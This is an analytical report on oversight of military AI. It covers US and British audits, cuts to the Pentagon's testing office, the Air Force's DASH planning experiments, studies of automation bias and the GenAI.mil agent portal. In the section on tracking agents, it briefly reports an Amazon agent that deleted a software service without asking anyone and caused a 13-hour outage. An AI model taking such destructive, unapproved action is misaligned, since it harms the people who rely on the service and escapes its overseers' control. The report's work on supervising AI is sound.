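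The AI office also had no checks to confirm that data arrived complete and accurate, and it did not tell the owners of other systems when a transfer failed. Request forms were inaccurate or incomplete for 26 of the 29 users with privileged access, which gives more control over a system than ordinary users have. The faulty forms make it hard to verify that these users were entitled to their access, but they do not prove that any access was improper.

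The auditors' main finding was that the office could not be sure its data were reliable. They warned that leaders might therefore make bad decisions about logistics or readiness, though leaders' staff could give only limited examples of routine use of Advana's non-financial data. Agents may make the problem more serious. If the stock data are incomplete, the spare-parts agent in the earlier example will order the wrong quantities however good its model is, and will do so faster than a clerk would.

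AI office officials said they had not thought the security standard applied to every system, and also mentioned staff turnover. The Pentagon agreed with 2 of the 12 recommendations and rejected or did not fully address the other 10. New teams had taken over parts of Advana by the time the audit came out in May 2026, and they may have inherited the faults if they kept the old connections.

The same method would work well for agents. Without access to the supplier's model, an auditor could take a list of agents' accounts, compare each account's permissions with what an official approved, and check a sample of logs for actions outside those limits.

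The table gives the latest published status of the main recommendations to the Pentagon.

| Auditor | Recommendation | Response and latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2022 | Review the AI strategy regularly | Done; annual process set out in March 2024 |
| GAO, 2023 | Write department-wide guidance on buying AI | Agreed; partially addressed by May 2025 |
| GAO, 2023 | Write guidance for the Army, Navy and Air Force | Agreed; all three open in early 2025 |
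| GAO, workforce review | Set a timeline for defining the AI workforce | Partly agreed; open in September 2025 |
| Department of Defense Inspector General, 2024 | Publish a plan for carrying out the AI strategy | Done |
| Department of Defense Inspector General, 2024 | Issue the AI office's directive and instruction | Open at publication; follow-up began in June 2026 |
| GAO, April 2026 | Collect and share lessons from AI purchases | Agreed |
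| Department of War Inspector General, May 2026 | Fix Advana's controls (12 recommendations) | Two agreed; ten unresolved at publication |
| GAO, October 2026 | Define the council's role; fill staffing gaps | Both agreed |

The Department of War Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) will check open recommendations from five earlier reports. One is a classified February 2026 evaluation of how the intelligence agency integrated Maven, so the public may never learn its findings. In October, GAO proposed that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that the Pentagon's agreement alone had not achieved much.

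### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, Hegseth ordered immediate cuts that left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. That was less than half its previous staff of 94, which included 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to The Washington Times (2025).

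Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. Cutting 48 posts could not save that much, since each post would have to cost over $6 million a year. Most of the saving would have to come from ending contractor support, which he ordered the office to do within seven days unless its leaders asked for a review.

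Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Hegseth reverse the decision, saying that it would lead to deaths and waste money (Warren's office, 2025). In October she and Representative Donald Norcross warned that the cuts endangered oversight of about $74.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). One year's expected saving is 0.4 percent of that sum. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the cost of faulty weapons will eventually exceed the savings. These predictions were made before anyone could observe the effects of the cuts.

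A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provided some evidence. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Even if all 46 remaining staff oversaw programmes, each would have nearly four, up from fewer than two. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Stopping work on a support contract had also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

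Staff also said the cuts increase the risk that troops will receive weapons with shortcomings nobody has documented. The summary of Scanlon (2026), *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, presents this as having already happened, but GAO's wording is more cautious. The staff had lost colleagues and had an interest in defending their office, but they knew better than anyone which tests they could no longer follow closely.

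The effect on AI testing is harder to establish. GAO's summary of the cuts does not separate programmes that use AI from the rest. The testing office's annual reports and oversight lists might help, but they have become much less accessible to the public, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability and has archived copies.

Losing specialists probably matters more for AI than for most hardware, because an AI weapon may need new tests whenever its model changes. The office's staff also worry that the services could use the "middle tier" route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, to avoid some tests. As of June 2026, the office was analysing its workload at Congress's request.

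### What British MPs and an information request found

In a 2025 report on the UK's AI capacity, the House of Commons Defence Committee found that small and non-traditional suppliers struggled with complex procurement and with getting security clearance for their staff. The committee urged the Ministry of Defence to become more comfortable with taking risks and developing products quickly. It also called for a wider change of culture, since cheap platforms and digital tools increasingly decide who has the military advantage.

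The ministry has since reorganised its buying, but complaints about access continue. In October 2026 Mike Martin, a member of the committee, told Forces News about small firms that had spent several years and £100,000 seeking defence work without getting an order. He meets one or two such firms a week. Their accounts help show what goes wrong, but firms that win contracts easily have less reason to see him.

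In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Some teams may still keep their own records.

An official might use an AI tool to summarise rules on storing ammunition and get a summary that leaves out an exception. If someone notices the error a year later, the ministry will have no central record for finding other documents written with the same tool. Its main AI policy may not help, because the policy exempts low-risk uses of office tools, and someone has to decide whether a particular document is low-risk.

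The ministry's approach is defensible, because officials are responsible for what they sign, whatever software they used, and a central log of every AI-assisted sentence would cost a lot and give managers little useful information. A cheaper option would be to record AI use only for documents that set rules for safety or the use of force, and have a second person check a sample of those documents.

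The ministry's ethics panel meets too rarely to examine every project, so it cannot fill this gap. It had met ten times by 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), or two or three times a year since it began in 2021. It has reviewed draft policies and some real cases. Overton also criticises the secrecy around British military AI and the ministry's reliance on private contractors.

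### Faults found in both countries

The clearest fault common to the United States and Britain is that outsiders cannot get a full list of where the armed forces use AI. The Pentagon has a list but does not have to publish it, though a new law could require it to. Britain's Ministry of Defence does not collect the information centrally for policy documents, so it would have to create the records before it could publish a list.

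Both countries also rely on people at lower levels to apply general principles, often with little help. American buyers had to teach themselves how to write AI contracts, and British staff have to check AI output on their own. Both countries also lack expert staff. GAO reported shortages in its reviews of AI purchases, Responsible AI and weapons testing, as did the inspector general in both reports on the AI office. In Britain, the committee found that slow security clearances keep out some of the people who could help.

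British MPs want the ministry to take more risks, while American auditors mostly want better records and clearer requirements. Maven's officials reconciled these seemingly conflicting demands by giving several suppliers relatively small contracts and testing the results before committing to larger purchases. A unit that buys an agent this way can tolerate a failed trial, as long as it records why the trial failed and the next unit can read that record.

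## What experiments and surveys with officers show about supervision

An auditor can find out whether a unit had someone check an AI system's advice, but rarely how well they checked it. An experiment can measure how well people check, because the researchers know which advice was wrong. The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with its battle managers since 2025, mostly to learn how fast and how well the tools plan. Most studies of how readily people accept a machine's mistakes have tested civilians and cadets.

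### The Air Force's planning experiments

Battle managers direct aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. In the Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing AI tools for one part of that job, and battle managers try them in a simulated war.

Most of the published figures come from the organisers. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reported the first round in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) and the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers the second. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes MASH, a larger experiment that then combined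 the three tasks.

| Round | Who took part | Task | Speed with AI | Quality of the machine's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Four companies and a military coding team; US and Canadian battle managers | Work out which actions are possible and allowed against an object | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid answers; errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Six companies and a military team; US battle managers | Choose the best weapon for a target | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many options; accuracy on par with people's |
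| DASH-3, September 2025 | Six companies and a military team; US, Canadian and British operators | Build a full plan of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 percent workable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Six companies and a military team; US Air Force and Space Force operators | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's estimate | No share published |

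The tools were clearly faster than human staff, but how much faster depends on how speed is measured. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that in the second round the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were 400 times faster per plan. The wait for the whole set was 120 times shorter. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the speedup at only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, so he was probably measuring something else.

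Practice may account for some of the gain in the first round, because the crews worked through one scenario without the tools before working through a similar one with them.

### Why the machine's plans improved

The general also said that some of the second round's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed such failures on the developers having only two weeks to write the software. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that to more than 90 percent. These results are consistent with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, because people made mistakes too.

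The best tool reached 97 percent in the third round, after many of the companies had already taken part in the second. Its developers had also prepared the data unusually well, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). They had standardised the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the data changed, and the one-minute figure does not seem to include the time this preparation took.

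In the third round, the organisers deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, with about 20 pages of background to read and an hour to work in. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on a familiar task. It is also a figure for the human planners in general, whereas the 97 percent is for the best of several tools.

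The simulation did not fully include weather either. Staff introduced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. The third round may therefore have been a weak test for the kind of fault the general described two months after the second round.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Henley does not give the number of operators or plans, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The Air Force also kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which AI models the tools used. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

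Linking the steps creates a new risk, because one tool's mistake becomes the next tool's input. If each of the three tools in MASH were right 90 percent of the time and none corrected an earlier error, 73 percent of the final plans would be free of mistakes. If each were right 97 percent of the time, 91 percent would be. The Air Force has not published the actual figure. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" showed faster decisions.

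Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers another DASH round, in which a Space Force member led the crew of operators. It also gives no speed or quality figures. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which makes the round more realistic. Ohlund wants future rounds to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That will make it harder to report a single percentage of workable plans, since competent judges may disagree.

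The published DASH results do not show how often crews approved plans that would have failed. That rate matters more for supervision than the number of plans the software wrote.

### How readily people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its accuracy justifies. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes it as the chief danger when people and military machines work together. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The War Zone reports that in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

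*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an adviser and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether its advice was correct.

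Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers more trusting of AI. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so they did not test this.

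Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz later repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after advice, and the comparison group 23 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, which is a similar ratio.)

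Changing an answer is often right, so the researchers also looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The comparison group followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of those trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

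Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it is sensible for an officer to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about that, but the cadets believed it anyway. A supplier's inflated claim about testing might therefore mislead them more than it would mislead civilians. This is a good reason for the description to come from independent testers, such as the Pentagon office whose staff Hegseth cut by half.

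It is harder to tell why the cadets did better, because the two groups differed in several ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male, while the cadets were 72 percent male. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right when practising. The public got 52 percent right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

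That difference in skill probably explains only a little of the gap. In the nine-country study, each extra correct practice answer was associated with about one percentage point less switching, and the cadets averaged just over one extra correct answer out of five. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it. An academy could check by giving cadets the test before and after a course and comparing their results with those of a second group that takes the course later.

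### What future officers think of AI

The West Point study also asked both groups whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. The table lists five of them, shortened, with the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
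| AI is more accurate than people | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses and more doubtful about its accuracy, a useful combination in someone who has to check its work. Overall trust scores were almost the same, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, so a survey that reported only those scores would have missed these differences.

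The statements are about AI in general, though, and a cadet who doubts its accuracy may still approve its plan when six others are waiting. Earlier surveys of military samples, by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, have a similar limit. Kahn and colleagues summarise them as finding that respondents trust AI in theory and hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners about AI's opportunities and risks in military, intelligence and other security work. These respondents have relevant jobs, but a survey of opinions can't show how they would act on a bad recommendation. A survey about supervision would need more specific questions, such as how many minutes an officer would spend checking a target before approving it, and what evidence the officer would open first.

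### An invented example: 30 plans in ten seconds

Suppose a planning tool gives a headquarters 30 plans in ten seconds. An officer needs two minutes to check each one for fuel, weapons, weather and legal limits, so checking all 30 takes an hour, but the commander has to choose within ten minutes.

If the officer checks every plan, the headquarters misses its deadline and works more slowly than it would without AI. At the pace of the second DASH round, human staff could write three plans in 16 minutes and check them in another six.

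The headquarters could assign six officers to check five plans each, if it has six with the right training. Or one officer could spend 20 seconds on each plan. That may be long enough to notice an aircraft with no weapon, but probably not an infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud. The officer could also check only the five plans that the tool ranks highest and leave the other 25 unchecked.

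Checking five is usually the most sensible choice, because the commander needs only one good plan. If 70 percent of the plans are workable and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all five are bad is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. But software often repeats a fault. A tool that fails to account for cloud may do so in all 30 plans, and the officer could spend the ten minutes rejecting five plans with the same mistake. Ordinary software could first reject plans that break known rules on fuel or weather, but it would miss faults that nobody had anticipated.

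In the second DASH round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes per solution, checking the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would take ten hours. The tool's ranking therefore determines which plans people read, as with the target-ranking agent described earlier. An experiment would be more useful to a commander if it measured the quality of the top five plans rather than the number the tool could write.

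A more accurate tool reduces the number of bad plans, but may also make the officer less likely to notice those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accept more wrong advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies.

Suppose a tool is right 70 percent of the time, and an officer who checks 1,000 of its plans catches 80 percent of the errors. Then 60 of the 300 bad plans get through. If the tool is instead right 97 percent of the time, and the officer grows less careful and catches only 30 percent of the errors, 21 of the 30 bad plans get through. The better tool is still safer, but the officer now stops nine bad plans instead of 240. British policy allows a team to count this officer as a safeguard when it rates a project's risk. A team that does so should measure the officer's catch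 rate again whenever the tool improves.

### Stress, long use and the developers' role

Participants in the aircraft test had only seconds to answer, but no lives depended on their answers. Crews in DASH also worked under pressure, but in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Real accidents suggest that stress can lead people to trust a machine too little or too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that the units' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Training crews to trust the machine less might have helped in 2003 but made things worse in 1988.

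*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Army and Navy air defence incidents with incidents involving Tesla cars and airliners. It recommends better design and procedures as well as training. For instance, a system that shows why it identified an aircraft as hostile would give a trained crew something to check in the seconds available.

These experiments were also short. The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and a DASH round lasts two weeks. An officer who uses a planning tool every day for a year may see hundreds of good plans before a bad one. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, started out sceptical but came to trust the tools within those two weeks, after seeing plans she called "about 80% solutions." Henley presents this growth in trust as a success, but it is one only if the crews kept finding what the plans lacked.

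In the DASH rounds, the companies' developers sat beside or behind the crews during the simulations, watched them work and changed the software in response to their comments. In MASH, the number and quality of the plans rose sharply in the second week. Having developers work alongside users is a good way to build software, and the Air Force uses the results to write requirements for later purchases. But the arrangement makes the rounds too easy a test of a finished product, because a headquarters at war will not have a programmer behind each chair to correct the tool or explain a strange result.

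The Air Force could learn much more about supervision by adding steps to a later round of testing. It could plant ten faulty plans among 200 and count how many the crews approve, then ask judges to grade the approved plans without knowing whether a person or the AI tool wrote them. Half the crews could start with the tool and half without it, to separate the tool's effect from that of practice. Three months later, the Air Force could repeat the test with crews that had used the tool every day, and keep the developers out of the room.

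## Office agents in use: GenAI.mil and similar tools

The Air Force crews used their AI planning tools for about two weeks at a time, but clerks, analysts and officers across the Pentagon have had GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, since 9 December 2025. Officials often announce how many people use it but have published almost nothing on how much time it saves or how often its agents make mistakes.

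### Models and networks

GenAI.mil opened with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, offered free training to all staff and said the tools met impact level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. It also claimed that linking Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but gave no error rate.

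Parts of the military already had their own AI tools. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by the special operations association SOAA, reports that the Air Force's NIPRGPT had about 700,000 users and closed on 31 December. Some users complained that the older tools were more advanced than GenAI.mil. Navy leaders nevertheless told all Navy and Marine Corps organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026, ExecutiveGov reports. A few separate tools remain, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is building another, ChatDIA, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*.

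ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August, also at impact level 5. Claude was supposed to join too, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Work on the military version of ChatGPT had begun in February. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former official said that one Pentagon agency builds a separate environment for each model, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

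Later models can arrive much faster. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day in May, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse, who directs defence strategy at Google's public sector business. That meets Hegseth's 30-day target, but thousands of agents could start behaving differently on the day of a release, and all their users would then face the spare-parts supply chief's problem at once.

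The Pentagon wants the same models on its classified networks. The War Department says the eight companies that signed agreements in May are to provide resources to run their AI there. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that frontier models would reach the secret and top secret networks and special access programmes, but he gave no date (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

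### How staff build an agent

In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets users build an agent without programming by describing a task in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out several steps, draw on various data sources and be shared with a team. Kelly (2026), writing for Google in *Gemini for Government*, gives examples such as drafting award nominations and breaking a project into a checklist.

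Many of these agents do less than the word "agent" suggests. One that drafts award nominations is close to a chatbot with saved instructions, because nothing changes until somebody submits the draft. Others have wider access. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said Marines were building tools that collect data from their email. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*, he warns that "the agent has access to everything the Marine has access to." The spare-parts agent, by contrast, had its own account and could not edit the stock database.

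Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). At about 3,000 a day, there were too many for security officials to examine one by one. The official said the agents had an authorisation to operate within "clear operational boundaries", which suggests that the Pentagon approves the platform and its limits rather than each agent.

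Some of the agents do more than paperwork. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the AI office, mentions agents that replace static manuals and give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". A wrong answer from one of these agents could do far more harm than a badly drafted award, but the published authorisation is the same for both uses.

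### How many people use it?

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the highest claimed user count. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave a lower figure in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The table lists both with the other main counts.

| Date in 2026 | Published figure | What it appears to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
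| Mid-April | 103,000 agents; 1.1 million sessions | Agents built; occasions when one person used one agent | Breaking Defense |
| May | 1.3 million people; "hundreds of thousands" of agents | Everyone who had ever used the portal; agents "deployed" | War Department |
| 14 May | 1.2 million users; over 60,000 agents | Users to date; agents "deployed" | Stanley |
| 12 June | 1.5 million people "every day" | Probably everyone who had ever used it | DefenseScoop |
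| August | 1.7 million "active users"; 100,000 agents | A supplier's summary, with no definition of "active" | CNAS |
| 22 September | 1.7 million people, about 500,000 of them heavy users | Everyone who had ever used it; people who use it almost daily | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million in one week | Weekly users | Graham |

Michael's claim that 1.5 million people used the portal "every day" is hard to believe, because three months later Mazol counted only half a million near-daily users. The 1.5 million figure fits the total number of people who had tried the portal at least once, which CDAO (2026) put at 1.6 million later in June.

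The two September figures also conflict, because the weekly user count is higher than the total number of people reported to have ever used the portal. Mazol may have repeated an old number, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million in early July. Or the weekly count may include a person once for each model they opened. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful for judging how much staff rely on the portal, although it is an estimate.

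How much use has grown depends on the baseline. Michael compared his 1.5 million users with 80,000 AI users in December, but NIPRGPT alone had reached about 700,000 people. Against that figure, the number of people who had tried a military chatbot roughly doubled, which is still fast for a portal six months old.

The agent counts are even less consistent. In May, one official document gave "over 60,000" and another gave "hundreds of thousands", at least three times as many. Both used the word "deployed" without defining it, and one may include private drafts that the other leaves out.

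### Building an agent and using it

In April, users started about 180,000 sessions a week with the 103,000 agents, fewer than two per agent. The portal had about 1.2 million users by then, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Even if each session had a different user, only about 15 percent of the portal's users would have run an agent in a given week.

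Use was also uneven. Some agents had thousands of sessions a week, while one person might try another once and never return to it. If 100 popular agents had 1,000 sessions each in a week, they would account for 100,000 of the 180,000, leaving the other 102,900 agents with an average of less than one session each that week. There are also signs that curiosity raised early use. The 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks averaged more than 220,000 a week, so the later rate of 180,000 may have been a decline.

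A session with an agent does not show that it helped, because the user may dislike the result and do the work by hand. Better evidence would be the time a task takes with and without the agent, including time spent checking, and the number of errors that remain. It would also help to know how many agents are still used after three months by people other than their builders. According to AFCEA, the military communications association, the Navy Department has issued a memorandum on AI adoption that covers measuring time savings.

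Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He is probably right about the department as a whole, but a unit can easily measure how long it takes to write a yearly report.

### Reports to Congress

Those reports are officials' favourite example. Michael described users who load their papers into the portal and spend five hours drafting a report that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". Glassman described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil and called the result its best report in five years. Neither official named the report, and Glassman's example relies on the team's assessment of its own work.

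If the staff in Michael's example spent another 40 hours verifying figures and sources, they would still save 155 hours. Skipping these checks would save the full 195 hours, but Congress might then base a decision on an invented number. The Pentagon could compare the quality of old and new reports by asking congressional staff to grade them without knowing which were which.

### Comparing counter-drone equipment

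Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led group that coordinates American drone defence, uses agents to help decide what to buy. After Falcon Peak, a month-long exercise in September 2026, it put the test data on each company's equipment in one place, where agents search and compare it. In *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), the task force's director, Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, says he can ask for a radar that detects small drones between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000, and get a table of everything the military has tested in ten years, ranked by performance.

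This task suits an agent because an officer can check the test records behind the top three products before spending any money. The ten-year span is a weakness because the Pentagon published common test standards only in 2026, and an older radar may rank higher just because it faced an easier test. Ross acknowledged that the answers are "only as good as the data". He expected to make purchasing decisions within days. The task force has not published a comparison of the agents' rankings with human analysts' rankings.

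### Deciding what is secret

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that applies AI to classification. Within six months the department is to start a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools the Air Force developed (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An Air Force notice from August cited outdated guides, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

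If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which currently only specially designated officials may make. The phrase could describe a database of those officials' decisions, or software that makes the decisions itself, which would be a much larger change.

Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification and help allies share information. He also worried that software could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an enemy could piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. A reviewer who looks at one document at a time would probably miss this.

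People could not check all of the work. If the department used ACME on the whole backlog and it got one page in a hundred wrong, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong marking. Spending one minute on every page in the backlog would take more than 2.3 million hours, or over 1,100 people working full-time for a year. Marking a page too low is also harder to undo than marking it too high, because staff can release an over-classified page later but cannot take back a secret. It would therefore make sense to let the software raise a marking alone but require an official to lower one.

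### The shortage of computing capacity

Stanley promotes the portal but worries about computing capacity. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said at the conference where Mazol gave his user count. He wants models sized for each job, since a small model can draft an award nomination with much less computing than a frontier model. But GenAI.mil users choose their own model, and those who don't see the bill have little reason to choose a smaller one.

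The Pentagon also wants to build more computing capacity, and has asked for nearly $30 billion for it in fiscal 2027 under a plan called AI Arsenal. Stanley's testimony describes national centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional centres of more than 10, and portable units of up to one megawatt for forces in the field.

Marcuse wants the Pentagon to move away from separate government data centres and find secure ways to use commercial ones. Google would benefit because it sells access to commercial data centres. Michael insists that secret and top secret work needs a specialised cloud isolated from other systems. Marcuse's proposal is more persuasive for unclassified office work, where most of the portal's users are.

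### Who keeps track of the agents?

Officials say users are supposed to review an agent's draft before submitting it, and Robert Malpass, a deputy AI chief, told a conference that a test team evaluates the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. Michael said the policies were clear and compared them to the rules for a web browser. That comparison works for a chatbot but not for an agent, which can carry out a series of actions on its own. Breaking Defense cites a reported case at Amazon in which an agent, without asking anyone, deleted a software service to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage.

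Training has not kept up with use. By May the Pentagon had trained about 30,000 people, 2.5 percent of the portal's users at the time, and in June there was a waiting list for training. A task force also places experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Enterprise Agents, the project meant to produce a playbook for secure office agents, was still being planned when *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (Federal News Network, 2026) covered it, although staff had already built their first 100,000 agents.

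The Marine Corps has the most specific public plan for supervision. Clark wants a registry that records who has each agent and who uses it, and he hopes it will reduce the number of agents. The Marine Corps (2026) announced an October programming competition with a track for GenAI.mil agents. The competition was meant to help build the registry, which Clark aimed to start using by the end of the year. The Navy Department's January memorandum ordered an inventory of AI tools rather than agents, so a command could report GenAI.mil as one tool without listing the hundreds of agents its staff had built there.

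A registry will be of limited use if an agent acts under its owner's name. If a log showed that a sergeant opened 400 personnel files at three in the morning, an investigator would need to know whether the sergeant, an agent or an intruder did it. Mallory Sword Glenn told the same forum as Clark that agents often lack unique identities, which makes it hard to trace their actions to a person. Her company, Okta, sells identity software, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no commercial interest in the matter, raised similar concerns about accountability.

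A shared agent may keep using outdated instructions after its builder has moved to another post. The Pentagon already counts agents' sessions, so it could suspend any agent that nobody has used for 90 days. It could also ask a named owner to renew each remaining agent every year. That would probably be enough for agents that only draft text. An agent that can read a whole mailbox should also get its own account, with access only to the folders it needs.

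## Command software in use: the Maven Smart System

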